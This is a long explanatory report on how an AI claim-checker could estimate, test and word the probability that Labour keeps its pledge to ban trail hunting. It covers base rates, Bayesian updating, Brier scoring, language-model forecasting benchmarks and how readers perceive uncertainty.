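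Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in 2024, so the government would lose a vote only if more than 80 of its MPs sided with a united opposition. That seems unlikely on trail hunting. TheyWorkForYou's *Hunting ban*, which summarizes MPs' voting records, shows that Andy Burnham always voted for a hunting ban and that comparable Labour MPs did so 98 percent of the time. Those votes concerned hunting live animals, and many current Labour MPs were not yet in Parliament, so the record is only indirect evidence about trail hunting.

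Resistance is more likely in the House of Lords, and some of it comes from Labour's own side. In March 2026 the Labour peer Ann Mallalieu described the ban as "a punch in the stomach" for people in her area. She recalled that the prime minister at the time of the Hunting Act 2004 had regretted spending 700 hours of parliamentary time on it (Hansard, 2026). By convention the Lords do not reject bills that carry out a manifesto promise, but they can amend and delay them. The Commons had to use the Parliament Acts to pass the Hunting Act without the Lords' consent.

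The cost is less clear. In January 2026 an MP asked whether Defra had assessed how a ban would affect rural economies, and the minister replied that the consultation would inform that assessment, according to UK Parliament's *Hunting* (2026). When the consultation opened in March, the government had still not assessed the social, economic and environmental effects, according to its statement in Hansard (2026). The checker can write that it found no official estimate of the cost, but it should not conclude that the ban would be free, since hunts employ people and the police would have to enforce the law.

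Little outside the government's control could stop the ban. Opponents might challenge it in court, but Britain's highest court rejected a human rights challenge to the Hunting Act in 2007.

The remaining obstacle is time. Ministers have repeated the commitment without giving a date. In September 2024 they promised further announcements "in due course" (UK Parliament, *Hunting*, 2024). In December 2025 an MP asked whether the government had agreed on a timeline, and the answer did not give one (UK Parliament, 2025). On 1 June 2026 the department again said in a written answer that it was committed to an effective ban (UK Parliament, 2026).

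The government's plans for the current session of Parliament do not include the ban. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), which set out those plans on 13 May, does not mention hunting. The next day's list in Hansard (2026) has 26 new bills, three draft bills and eight bills carried over from the previous session, none of which concerns hunting. However, the list allows for "other measures", and Burnham became prime minister two months later, so the government could still add a bill.

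Three hunting bills could be mistaken for a government bill to carry out Labour's pledge, so a checker must look at who introduced a bill and in which parliament. The Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan introduced a bill to amend the Hunting Act in April 2026, and another after the new session began. UK Parliament's *Hunting Act 2004 (Amendment) Bill* (2026) lists the second one, dated 15 July, as a private member's bill. Most such bills do not progress, according to Westminster Brief's *Hunting Act 2004 (Amendment) Bill* (2026). Allen (2026) explains in *The Hunting with Dogs Bill* that a separate bill in the Northern Ireland Assembly would ban trail hunting there.

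Defra also has work to do before it can finish a bill. Its consultation asked which kinds of participation should be an offense, and whether people could still use animal scents to train dogs for purposes such as pest control. A checker answering in December should first look for the delayed summary of responses, which is due by the end of the year.

On this evidence, the checker should grade the pledge "no obstacle found" and add that the government has not scheduled a bill. It shouldn't list "lack of parliamentary time" as an outside obstacle. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so when ministers say they are waiting for time, they mean that other bills come first.

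The Lords could still turn a delay into an obstacle. To override them under the Parliament Acts, the Commons must pass a bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its second reading (the first main debate) in the first session and its final passage through the Commons in the second. The next election is due by August 2029. If the current session lasts about a year, there will probably be time for two more, and a bill introduced in 2027 could become law despite determined opposition from the Lords. But the previous session lasted almost two years. If this one does too, and the government waits until the next to introduce the bill, it will have only one session left, too few to force the ban through before the election.

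## Turning the evidence into a probability and testing it

The obstacle checks on the trail hunting ban found nothing outside the government's control that would stop it, and no scheduled bill. A claim-checker can turn these findings into a probability by starting from the chance for an average pledge still open at mid-term, 50 to 65 percent, and updating it with Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

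The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the government will keep the pledge, divided by the probability of seeing it if the government won't.

The arithmetic is the same as for the odds ratios in Thomson and colleagues' model, but those came from thousands of pledges. No study has estimated a likelihood ratio for a finished consultation or a missing bill, so the checker should present the ratio as a judgment.

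### Updating the trail hunting estimate

By mid-term the government had consulted on the ban and drafted a definition of the offense. Suppose governments get that far with 60 percent of the open pledges they will later keep and 30 percent of those they will never keep. The ratio for this evidence is then 60/30, or 2.

The missing bill is evidence against a ban. Suppose that at this stage governments have no bill scheduled for 50 percent of the pledges they will later keep and 80 percent of the others. The ratio for this evidence is 50/80, or 0.625. If the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group of pledges, the checker can multiply their ratios to get 1.25.

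All four percentages are invented, but writing them down lets a critic see which ones to change. A critic who thinks governments often consult in order to delay could raise the 30 percent to 50, which lowers the combined ratio to 0.75. If the critic instead thinks a missing bill is equally common in both groups, the combined ratio rises to 2.

| Judgment | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 65% |
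|---|---|---|---|
| Governments often consult to delay | 0.75 | 43% | 58% |
| Both pieces of evidence count as first assumed | 1.25 | 56% | 70% |
| The missing bill tells us nothing | 2 | 67% | 79% |

The defensible range is therefore about 43 to 79 percent, and the middle row centers on 63 percent.

A checker can easily count the same evidence twice. The starting estimate is already for a pledge unkept after two years, so the checker can't lower it again for the delay. Ministers' repeated assurances and the consultation both show that the government hasn't dropped the pledge, so the checker shouldn't apply a full ratio for each.

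Some news should get a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, Morning Star's *MP presents bill for full fox hunting ban* reports that more than 60 MPs and peers signed a letter calling for "a meaningful ban on hunting with hounds", but politicians write such letters about pledges that governments later keep as well as ones they abandon.

Weak evidence also does little to narrow a wide range. If the starting estimate could be anywhere from 32 to 78 percent, a ratio of 1.25 changes the range to 37 to 82 percent. If the government instead introduces its own bill, and this is ten times as likely for a pledge it will keep as for one it will break, the range becomes 82 to 97 percent. Looking for a bill every week will therefore improve the estimate more than refining the ratio for the consultation.

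### The Brier score

The usual way to score a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the party kept the pledge and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If a checker gives the trail hunting ban a 63 percent chance, that forecast will score 0.14 if the ban happens and 0.40 if it doesn't.

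Now imagine a checker that answers 86 percent for every British pledge, the rate at which earlier governing parties at least partly kept theirs. If the next governments match that rate, its expected score is:

0.86 × 0.14² + 0.14 × 0.86² = 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.12

This checker is perfectly calibrated, because the parties keep 86 percent of the pledges to which it gives a probability of 86 percent. But it has no discrimination, because it doesn't give higher probabilities to the pledges that parties keep than to those they break. It therefore can't help a user judge which of two pledges a party is more likely to keep.

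The table compares it with two other checkers on the same 100 hypothetical pledges, of which 80 are easier and 20 harder.

| Checker | Easier pledges (76 of 80 kept) | Harder pledges (10 of 20 kept) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 86% | 86% | 0.120 |
| Discriminating and calibrated | 95% | 50% | 0.088 |
| Discriminating but overconfident | 99% | 10% | 0.121 |

The overconfident checker sorts the pledges as well as the calibrated one, but its extreme probabilities cost it the whole advantage. We can see this by splitting the score into parts:

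Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + r(1 − r)

Here r is the share of all pledges that were kept. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual rate. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's actual rate and r. For the overconfident checker, this gives 0.033 − 0.032 + 0.120.

A developer can correct overconfidence without improving the model's reasoning. If the model gives some pledges a 99 percent chance, the developer can check how often such pledges are kept and publish that figure instead. *FutureEval*, a summary of the AI tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that most winners do something similar, combining several forecasts, recalibrating the result and capping the most extreme probabilities. These corrections would not help the checker that always answers 86 percent,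 because it would still give every pledge the same probability.

A Brier score means little without the base rate for the same pledges. In Canada, where Justin Trudeau's second government at least partly kept 52 percent of its promises, a checker that gave every promise a 52 percent chance would have scored 0.25. A score of 0.20 would have shown some skill there, but in Britain it would be much worse than always predicting the British base rate.

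### How many pledges it takes to tell 80 percent from 90

Suppose a checker gives a group of pledges 90 percent, but their true chance is 80 percent. With 20 such pledges, we would expect governments to keep 16 instead of 18. A well-calibrated checker would see 16 or fewer about 13 percent of the time, so 20 pledges can't settle the matter. The number needed is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

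The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of catching the error. All 86 must be pledges that the checker gave a probability of about 90 percent. Detecting a difference between two groups of pledges, one kept 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, would take about 200 pledges in each group.

These numbers assume independent pledges. Pledges by one government tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information:

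effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two pledges by the same government. If British governments' fulfillment rates typically differ from the average by six points, as the earlier estimate suggests, ρ is about 0.06²/(0.86 × 0.14), or 0.03. A hundred pledges from one government are then worth about 25 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 33, so no single government could supply the 86 needed.

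Four governments with 100 such pledges each would just be enough. Comparative studies found a wider spread of 16 points, which would require 19 governments. Fewer may be needed if the checker's forecasts already account for some of the reasons governments differ, such as whether they have a majority.

Some pledges share a much narrower obstacle. Labour promised to ban trail hunting, imports of hunting trophies and the use of snares. All three pledges are waiting at Defra, which says it wants to ban snares "as swiftly as possible", according to ShootingUK's *Snare ban in England* (2026). If one crowded parliamentary session blocks all three, a checker that gave each an 80 percent chance of being kept will have three bad scores with one cause. For this reason, Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its tournament for AI systems, and a pledge record should do the same.

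### How well language models forecast now

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the longest-running comparison of language models with expert humans. The humans are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half the questions are generated from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

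In *ForecastBench* (2024), expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. In late 2025 the gap was 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports results statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', so one system may have caught up sooner.

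Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had reached the superforecasters' level by July 2026. The best came from Cassi AI (p = 0.41 for the difference from the superforecasters), and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was.

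Metaculus compares AI systems and professional forecasters on the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the latest tournament, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 × ln(bot probability/human probability). If the professionals gave 70 percent to something that happened, a gap of 0.26 points would mean the bots gave it 69.8 percent, and the 20-point gap from the second quarter of 2025 would mean they gave it 57 percent.

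Bots have also done well in contests open to the public. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the competing systems.)

These are mostly specialized systems that run many searches and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general chatbots are about six months behind them and expects the chatbots to match top humans by the end of the year. A general chatbot that answers a question about trail hunting in one pass may therefore do worse than the tournament results suggest.

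### Why those results may not carry over to pledges

None of these competitions gives a separate score for election pledges, and their questions differ from pledges in ways that matter.

Pledges differ from tournament questions mainly in how long they take to resolve. The questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament all resolved within about five months, and 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Metaculus prompted its own bots to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That advice is sensible for a question such as whether Parliament will ban trail hunting by next month. Over a whole term it would mislead a model badly, because British governments have at least partly kept most of their promises to change things. A developer who reuses a tournament prompt for pledges should remove the advice or limit it to short deadlines.

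ForecastBench has a similar limitation. It includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far skew toward the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding faults, but this one exists because the benchmark is too new for its longest-range questions to have resolved.

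ForecastBench also differs in showing forecasters the current price for each market question, so a model can do well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

Dominus also compared the Institute's own baseline models with and without the market price. The scores are on the Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. The baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Those models lacked the search tools of the leading systems, so 51.5 understates what a good claim-checker would score. But most pledges have no market price, so a score achieved with prices may not hold for them.

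Many questions about pledges are also conditional, such as "If Labour introduces a bill in 2027, will it pass before the election?" Alexander reports that when the Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. A newer test is under way.

### Testing for overconfidence and ignored base rates

A model can quote a base rate in its answer and still ignore it in its estimate. Developers can test for this by giving the model the same evidence with different base rates. If a pledge has one piece of bad news with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the model should answer 75 percent when it starts from the British base rate of 86 percent, and 40 percent when it starts from the Dutch rate of 57 percent. A model that answers about 60 percent both times has neglected the base rate.

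The developer should make up the pledge and the country for this test. Otherwise the model may recognize a real case and answer from memory.

A related test is to ask the reverse question. The chances that a government will keep a pledge and that it won't should add up to 100 percent, so a model that gives 70 percent for both is favoring whichever outcome the question names. Asking several times also helps. Metaculus' bots make five forecasts for each question and submit a combination of them. If five answers range from 40 to 85 percent, a user shouldn't see only the last one.

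A model can answer 95 percent every time about pledges that governments keep 80 percent of the time, so consistent answers aren't necessarily calibrated. Phrases like "very confident" in a model's output need testing against outcomes too, just as the number does.

### Guessing and abstaining

A forecast also depends on facts, and models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions from many fields. It takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

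| Model | Guessing rate | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI models and Claude ran at their maximum effort settings, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort.

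A guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so it differs from the overall error rate. GPT-6.2 Astra knows more than nearly every other model, so it has fewer occasions to guess. But suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions about Parliament. The one with a 59 percent guessing rate would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, so 29 percent of all its answers would be wrong. The one with a 4 percent rate would give about two wrong answers, or 3 percent of its total.

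A wrong guess about one fact can greatly distort a forecast. If a model fills a gap in its evidence with an unsourced claim that ministers have introduced a trail hunting bill, a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise its estimate from 63 to 94 percent. The checker should therefore change the estimate only when it finds a source for the new fact.

A checker that has no specific evidence about a British pledge can still report the British base rate, with a note that it found nothing further. If it declines to forecast some pledges, its published record must count them. In the earlier example, the calibrated checker could improve its score from 0.088 to 0.048 just by skipping the 20 harder pledges, though its forecasts would be no better.

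### Late outcomes and hindsight

A pledge from the 2024 election may have no final verdict until 2029. GPT-4o came out weeks before that election. Even if someone had recorded its forecast for every Labour pledge on election day, the results would arrive long after most users had moved on to other models. They would still help evaluate the method, for example by showing whether its likelihood ratios were too large, but they would provide little evidence about the model in use by then.

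Past terms already have verdicts against which to test a current model, but the model's training data probably includes the outcomes. For example, a model prompted to forecast, as of May 2022, whether the Australian Labor Party will keep the stage-three tax cuts may mention inflation and give a low probability. That would look like foresight, although the model could have learned from its training data that the government changed the cuts in 2024.

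Memorizing some outcomes can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of half the British pledges in a test. It assigns 99 percent to those that were fulfilled, 1 percent to those that weren't, and the base rate of 86 percent to the rest. Its Brier score would be about 0.06, half what it would get by assigning 86 percent to every pledge. On new pledges, it would do no better than the base rate.

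Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't remove the information. *ForecastBench* warns that the stated end date of a model's training data can be misleading, so developers can't fully rely on that either.

The base rate can also introduce hindsight. The 86 percent comes from governments elected between 1974 and 1992, so it already includes the results of any pledges from those governments used in a test. For each government tested, the developer should recalculate the rate using only earlier governments, which leaves very little data for the first few.

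### Dated searches, milestones and markets

Several remedies help, though none replaces a record of real forecasts.

**Dated retrieval** limits the checker to documents published before the forecast date. This keeps later news out of the search results, but not out of the model's memory. It also depends on correct dates. Protect the Wild's campaign page *End Hunting Now* says nobody knows when legislation on trail hunting will reach Parliament, but the page has no date, so a test with a forecast date in early 2026 would have to leave it out. Other pages keep their original date after an update. For new forecasts, the checker should save a copy of every page it used. Developers can then run a newer model on the same pages and compare its forecast with the original, as long as the outcome is still unknown.

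Using a model whose training ended before a past term began would avoid the memory problem and make the test fair, but it would test an old model.

Forecasts about short-term milestones can be tested while the model is still in use. For a pledge to ban trail hunting, a checker could forecast whether Defra will publish its summary of consultation responses by 31 December 2026, or whether the next King's Speech will include a ban. A few hundred such questions from several countries could resolve within a year.

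Milestones also make the long forecast easier to examine:

P(ban by the election) = P(bill introduced in time) × P(bill becomes law | introduced in time)

If the two chances are 70 and 90 percent, their product is 63 percent. But small errors compound over several steps. A checker that gives each of three steps a 90 percent chance when the true chance is 85 percent will forecast 73 percent for a pledge with a 61 percent chance. The checker could therefore look nearly calibrated on each step but overestimate the pledge's chance by 12 points.

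People should review the milestone questions before the checker forecasts them. Good Judgment reports that in its trials, models wrote questions that had ambiguous criteria or relied on data that didn't exist. "Will the government make progress on trail hunting?" would be useless as a test, because almost any announcement could count as progress.

Prediction markets sometimes ask whether a government will pass a law or take some other action by a given date. Where such a question matches the pledge, the market price is a useful benchmark, and the checker should record its own forecast before retrieving the price. A checker that repeats the price may give users a good answer, but this doesn't show that it can forecast the many pledges that have no market. Markets also tend to cover subjects that interest traders, so good results on those subjects may not extend to minor pledges.

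### The record a checker needs before it publishes a number

A tested probability should at least be more useful than the base rate. The discriminating checker in the earlier example had a real advantage of 0.032 Brier points over always answering "86 percent". The difference between their scores on a single pledge has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so an 80 percent chance of detecting the advantage requires (2.8 × 0.17/0.032)², or about 220, independent forecasts.

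That suggests the following minimum. The thresholds are a judgment, and a developer could reasonably set them higher.

| Requirement | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Resolved forecasts, all recorded before the outcome | Worth about 220 independent ones |
| Forecasts near each level the checker publishes | Worth about 86 independent ones near 90% |
| Benchmark | A better Brier score than the base rate on the same questions |
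| Coverage | Every question asked, including those the checker declined |
| System | The same model, prompts and search tools that users get |
| Time horizon | Similar to that of the published forecasts |

If 100 British pledges from one government provide only as much information as about 25 independent ones, a pledge record of this size would need to cover around nine governments. No model released in 2026 can have been in use for even one government's full term, so a claim-checker can't yet publish its own probability for a five-year pledge as a tested forecast.

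A claim-checking service could build a sufficient record for milestones within a year or two if it drew questions from enough governments and subjects. It could then publish probabilities for new milestones, but would need to repeat at least part of the test whenever the developer changed the model.

For the trail hunting ban, the checker can publish its calculation, which combines a starting range of 50 to 65 percent with a likelihood ratio between 0.75 and 2 to give a result between 43 and 79 percent. It should label the starting range as an estimate based partly on Canadian data, and the ratio as its own judgment. A user who disagrees with either can substitute another value and see how much the result changes.

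## Wording the answer

The calculation for the trail hunting ban gives a range of 43 to 79 percent. A user who asks "Will Labour ban trail hunting?" should get that range, along with facts that are much better supported, such as the wording of the promise and the dates of the consultation. If a claim-checker states all of it in the same confident tone, the user can't tell which parts to rely on.

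### Six kinds of assertion

The table ranks what a checker might assert about a pledge, from best supported to least.

| Assertion | Evidence required | Model sentence | Usual overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the party promised | The party's own words, with the place | "Labour's 2024 manifesto says 'We will ban trail hunting' (p. 59)." | "Labour promised to end fox hunting." |
| What the government has done | A dated record, official if possible | "The government consulted on a ban from 26 March to 18 June 2026." | "The ban is going through." |
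| What stands in the way | Laws, seat totals, timetables | "A ban needs an act of Parliament, and the government has not scheduled a bill." | "Nothing can stop the ban." |
| How often parties kept comparable pledges | A published count, with its countries, years and definition | "British governing parties at least partly kept 86 percent of their pledges between 1974 and 1997." | "Labour keeps 86 percent of its promises." |
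| How likely this pledge is | A calculation the user can inspect, or a tested record | "A rough estimate is 40 to 80 percent by the next election." | "There is a 63 percent chance of a ban." |
| Whether the politician means it | Evidence of what the politician believed at the time | "Ministers say they are committed to a ban. Their record can't show whether they mean it." | "They never intended to do it." |

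A user who doubts either of the first two model sentences can check it against the document. The overstatements beside them differ from accurate wording by only a few words. "A bill on trail hunting is before Parliament" would also mislead, because most readers would assume that Neil Duncan-Jordan's private member's bill was a government bill.

The base rate is easier to check than many feasibility judgments, since anyone can recount 494 pledges out of 575. It ranks lower because it describes what earlier governments did with other pledges, and the user asked about this one. The order can vary by case. If the only evidence on obstacles is a minister's assurance that a policy is "fully funded", the base rate is the better guide.

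### Whether the politician means it

Pledge counts record what happened, regardless of what anyone intended. Researchers would give a promised ban the same verdict whether the minister sincerely supported it but lost the vote or cynically stalled it.

Journalists' labels work the same way. Under *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, PolitiFact can rate a promise "Promise Broken" because the legislature refused to support it, even if the president pushed hard for it.

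Official assurances don't settle the question either, because a government could give them whether it meant to keep its promise or was stalling. For example, the government replied to Rowley's petition, *Stop the ban on trail hunting*, that it was committed to an "effective, enforceable ban".

To support "they lied", a checker would need evidence from the time of the promise, such as a memo showing that party leaders had already decided not to carry it out. A later change of mind isn't enough. If such a memo turned up, the checker should report what it contains and who wrote it, and let the user judge the motive.

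### What fact-checkers do with predictions

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) sets standards for fact-checking organizations worldwide. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires members to tell users what "isn't fact-checkable", set out the evidence for and against a claim, and name their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. It has no rule on predictions, but a forecast could meet the last two requirements if it came with a published calculation and not just a percentage.

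PolitiFact is wary of checking politicians' predictions. Its chief correspondent, Louis Jacobson, says the staff can't always check predictions or opinions, in the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025). The publishers' association WAN-IFRA is blunter in an article about PolitiFact, saying fact-checking is about facts, "not opinions and predictions".

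PolitiFact's interim ratings for promises also describe the present rather than forecast. "In the Works" means that someone has proposed the promised action or is considering it, and "Stalled" means that nothing is moving. When PolitiFact writes about the future, it tends to report obstacles. Before Trump's second term, for example, Jacobson (2025) reported in *PolitiFact kicks off the MAGA-Meter to track Donald Trump’s promises* that immigration experts thought mass deportations could fail over cost and constitutionality, but he gave no probability.

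Full Fact goes further, because its ratings "appears on track" and "appears off track" are verbal forecasts. In early December 2026, it rated 24 of its 96 pledges achieved, six not kept and six unclear or disputed. Of the 60 still open, it rated 20 on track and seven off track. It rated the other 33 "in progress" or "wait and see", so its staff declined to forecast more than half of the open pledges, even after studying all of them.

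A claim-checker that follows these practices would check the facts behind a statement like "Labour will ban trail hunting" and give any forecast under a separate label, instead of rating the statement true or false. A chatbot also has to follow its developer's rules on political answers.

### Numbers, words and ranges

Readers interpret words such as "likely" very differently from the people who write them. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from the UN climate panel's reports on people in 24 countries. The panel uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90 percent. Readers typically took its terms to mean chances much closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also included the numbers.

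On the panel's scale, "about as likely as not" covers 33 to 66 percent and "likely" starts at 66, so neither term fits a range of 43 to 79 percent. A checker could describe the middle of the range as "somewhat more likely than not", but it should print the numbers beside the words.

Admitting uncertainty may lower users' trust, by an amount that depends on the wording. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues report five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. These experiments concerned facts such as unemployment figures, so the effect could be different for a forecast about a party the reader dislikes.

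Giving a percentage may also preserve more credibility when an unlikely event happens. In experiments on natural hazards, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) found that experts lost more credibility when they had called the event "unlikely" than when they had given a percentage.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A hedge therefore seems to work better when it is clearly about the answer's reliability than when readers could take it as a remark about the subject.

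Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is a problem for a claim-checker, because a careful answer about a pledge tends to be long, and it is a good reason to give a short answer first that includes its uncertainty and to offer the details separately.

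The range "43 to 79 percent" shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions, but many readers will take it for a margin of error like the one in an opinion poll. A checker should therefore state the assumption behind each end. It should also round the figures to 40 and 80, since the last digits mean nothing here.

A percentage is useless unless the reader knows what it measures. Semblen's automated analysis of the White House's promise list attaches "85%" to the label "Exaggeration/Hyperbole". A reader could take that as the chance that the label is correct or as a measure of how exaggerated the passage is. For a pledge, the checker should name the event and the deadline in the same sentence as the number.

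### How people judge kept and broken promises

Readers give "broken" more weight than "kept". In a survey experiment in *Asymmetric Accountability* (2019), Naurin, Soroka and Markwat found that people reacted more strongly to broken promises than to kept ones. So a government that keeps one pledge and breaks another of equal importance can expect to lose support overall.

In *What Citizens Think about Whether Governing Parties Fulfil Election Pledges*, Brandenburg and Thomson describe questions they placed in the British Election Study about specific, prominent pledges. In a 2019 article, they reported that people's judgments of pledges depended partly on how much they trusted parties and which party they supported. Two users can therefore read the same accurate timeline and reach different verdicts.

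In *Promises Kept, Promises Broken, and Those Caught in the Middle*, Bonilla (2022) tested partly kept promises in two American experiments. The second had 2,303 participants, some of whom read about a politician who had promised to fund a border wall or, in the Democratic version, to fight it. They then learned that the politician had kept, partly kept or broken the promise. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

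| Outcome | Liking, own party | Success, own party | Success, other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Partly kept | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Broken | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

People liked a politician from their own party about as much for partly keeping the promise as for keeping it fully. The outcome made no significant difference to how much they liked a politician from the other party, but it did affect how successful they thought that politician had been. Bonilla concludes that party loyalty matters most when it's ambiguous whether a promise was kept. On the success question, though, the gap between the parties was widest for the fully kept promise, at 0.22, compared with 0.13 for the partly kept one.

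In the "partly kept" version, the Republican politician had secured no money for the wall, but had helped local police work with immigration officers and kept talking about the subject. A pledge researcher would rate the promise to fund a wall "not fulfilled", but supporters apparently gave credit for related work and for sounding committed.

Something similar could easily happen with trail hunting, where the government has held a consultation and repeated its promise several times. A checker should open with the fact that there is no ban yet, because opening with those steps invites Labour supporters to count them as partial delivery.

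### Using the label "broken"

"Broken" suggests somebody is at fault, which the trackers' definitions don't require. Labour promised a new returns and enforcement unit with 1,000 extra staff to speed up the removal of people with no right to stay in Britain. According to Full Fact's *What progress has Keir Starmer made on Labour's 'first steps for change'?* (2026), the government moved the equivalent of 1,000 full-time staff to this work but decided not to set up a separate unit. Full Fact rates the pledge "not kept", and a user who saw only that label would probably assume the government hadn't provided the staff.

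"Not kept" is the better label for a claim-checker, and the reason should be in the same sentence: "Labour did not set up the unit it promised, though it moved 1,000 staff to the work." Sometimes a promise is not kept because events made it irrelevant. Jacobson recalls that Joe Biden made many promises about COVID in 2020, and that some of the promises PolitiFact tracks were irrelevant by the time it gave them a final rating. The claim-checker should tell the user this too, but the promise still counts as not kept.

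It's fairer to require the same evidence for "not kept" as for "kept", even though people react so strongly to broken promises. Requiring more for "not kept" would favor whichever party is in government, since its pledges are the ones under review. It's also fairer to use a third label when the evidence supports neither. Full Fact, for example, rates Labour's pledge not to raise income tax rates as "unclear or disputed". The government left the rates alone but extended a freeze on the thresholds, so people will pay more tax than they otherwise would have.

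Full Fact rates a pledge "not kept" once the government abandons it, while a checker that judges a ban at the end of the term would wait. Waiting is also defensible, because a government can revive an abandoned policy. If ministers dropped the trail hunting ban, the checker that waits could write: "The government has abandoned this pledge but has until the next election to revive it."

### When to give no number

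A checker should decline to give a probability if it can't name the event and the deadline, if the number would come only from the model's general impression, or if the range is too wide to be informative. Instead of "between 10 and 90 percent", it should say that the outcome is uncertain, because the figures would add only the appearance of a calculation.

When a checker declines to give a number, it can still report the promise, the progress and the obstacles, and name the next event that would change the outlook. For a hypothetical pledge in a country without a usable pledge count, it might write: "There is no reliable count of past pledges to base a percentage on. The bill passed its first vote in May, and the second is due in March." A user can check both dates and will know in March whether to ask again.

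When a user insists on a single number but the checker has a range, the checker should repeat the range and explain which assumption leads to each end. The midpoint for trail hunting, about 60 percent, would look more exact than the range but depend on the same guesses.

### Two answers about trail hunting

This is a short answer, as of 5 December 2026:

> Labour has not yet banned trail hunting, and it's uncertain whether it will. It promised the ban in 2024 and has the votes to pass it, but its plans for this session of Parliament don't include a bill. A ban by the next election, due by August 2029, looks somewhat more likely than not, at a rough, untested estimate of 40 to 80 percent.

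A user who wants the reasons could then read a longer one:

> There is no ban on trail hunting yet. Labour's 2024 manifesto says "We will ban trail hunting" but gives no date, so this answer uses the next general election as the deadline. The government consulted on a ban from 26 March to 18 June 2026, and officials were still analyzing the responses in mid-October. A ban in England and Wales needs an act of Parliament. Labour has a large majority in the House of Commons, but the plans it published in May for the current session don't include a bill, and the House of Lords could delay one. British governing parties at least partly kept 86 percent of their pledges between 1974 and 1997, but pledges still open halfway through a term are kept less often. The chance of a ban by the election is roughly 40 to 80 percent. It's nearer 40 if governments often consult in order to delay, and nearer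 80 if the lack of a planned bill means little. The chance would rise sharply if the government introduced a bill. This estimate relies on judgment and some Canadian data, and nobody has tested the method on enough pledges to know how accurate it is. Ministers say they are committed to a ban, but their record can't show whether they mean it.

Each part of the longer answer depends on a particular result:

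| Part of the answer | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The promise | Labour's manifesto, p. 59 |
| The election as deadline | Full Fact's practice for pledges without a date |
| The consultation and its analysis | Full Fact for the opening date, Defra for the closing date, ShootingUK for October |
| The need for an act covering both countries | Defra's account of the law |
| Labour's majority | More than 170 seats in 2024 |
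| No bill in the session's plans | The King's Speech and the list of bills in Hansard |
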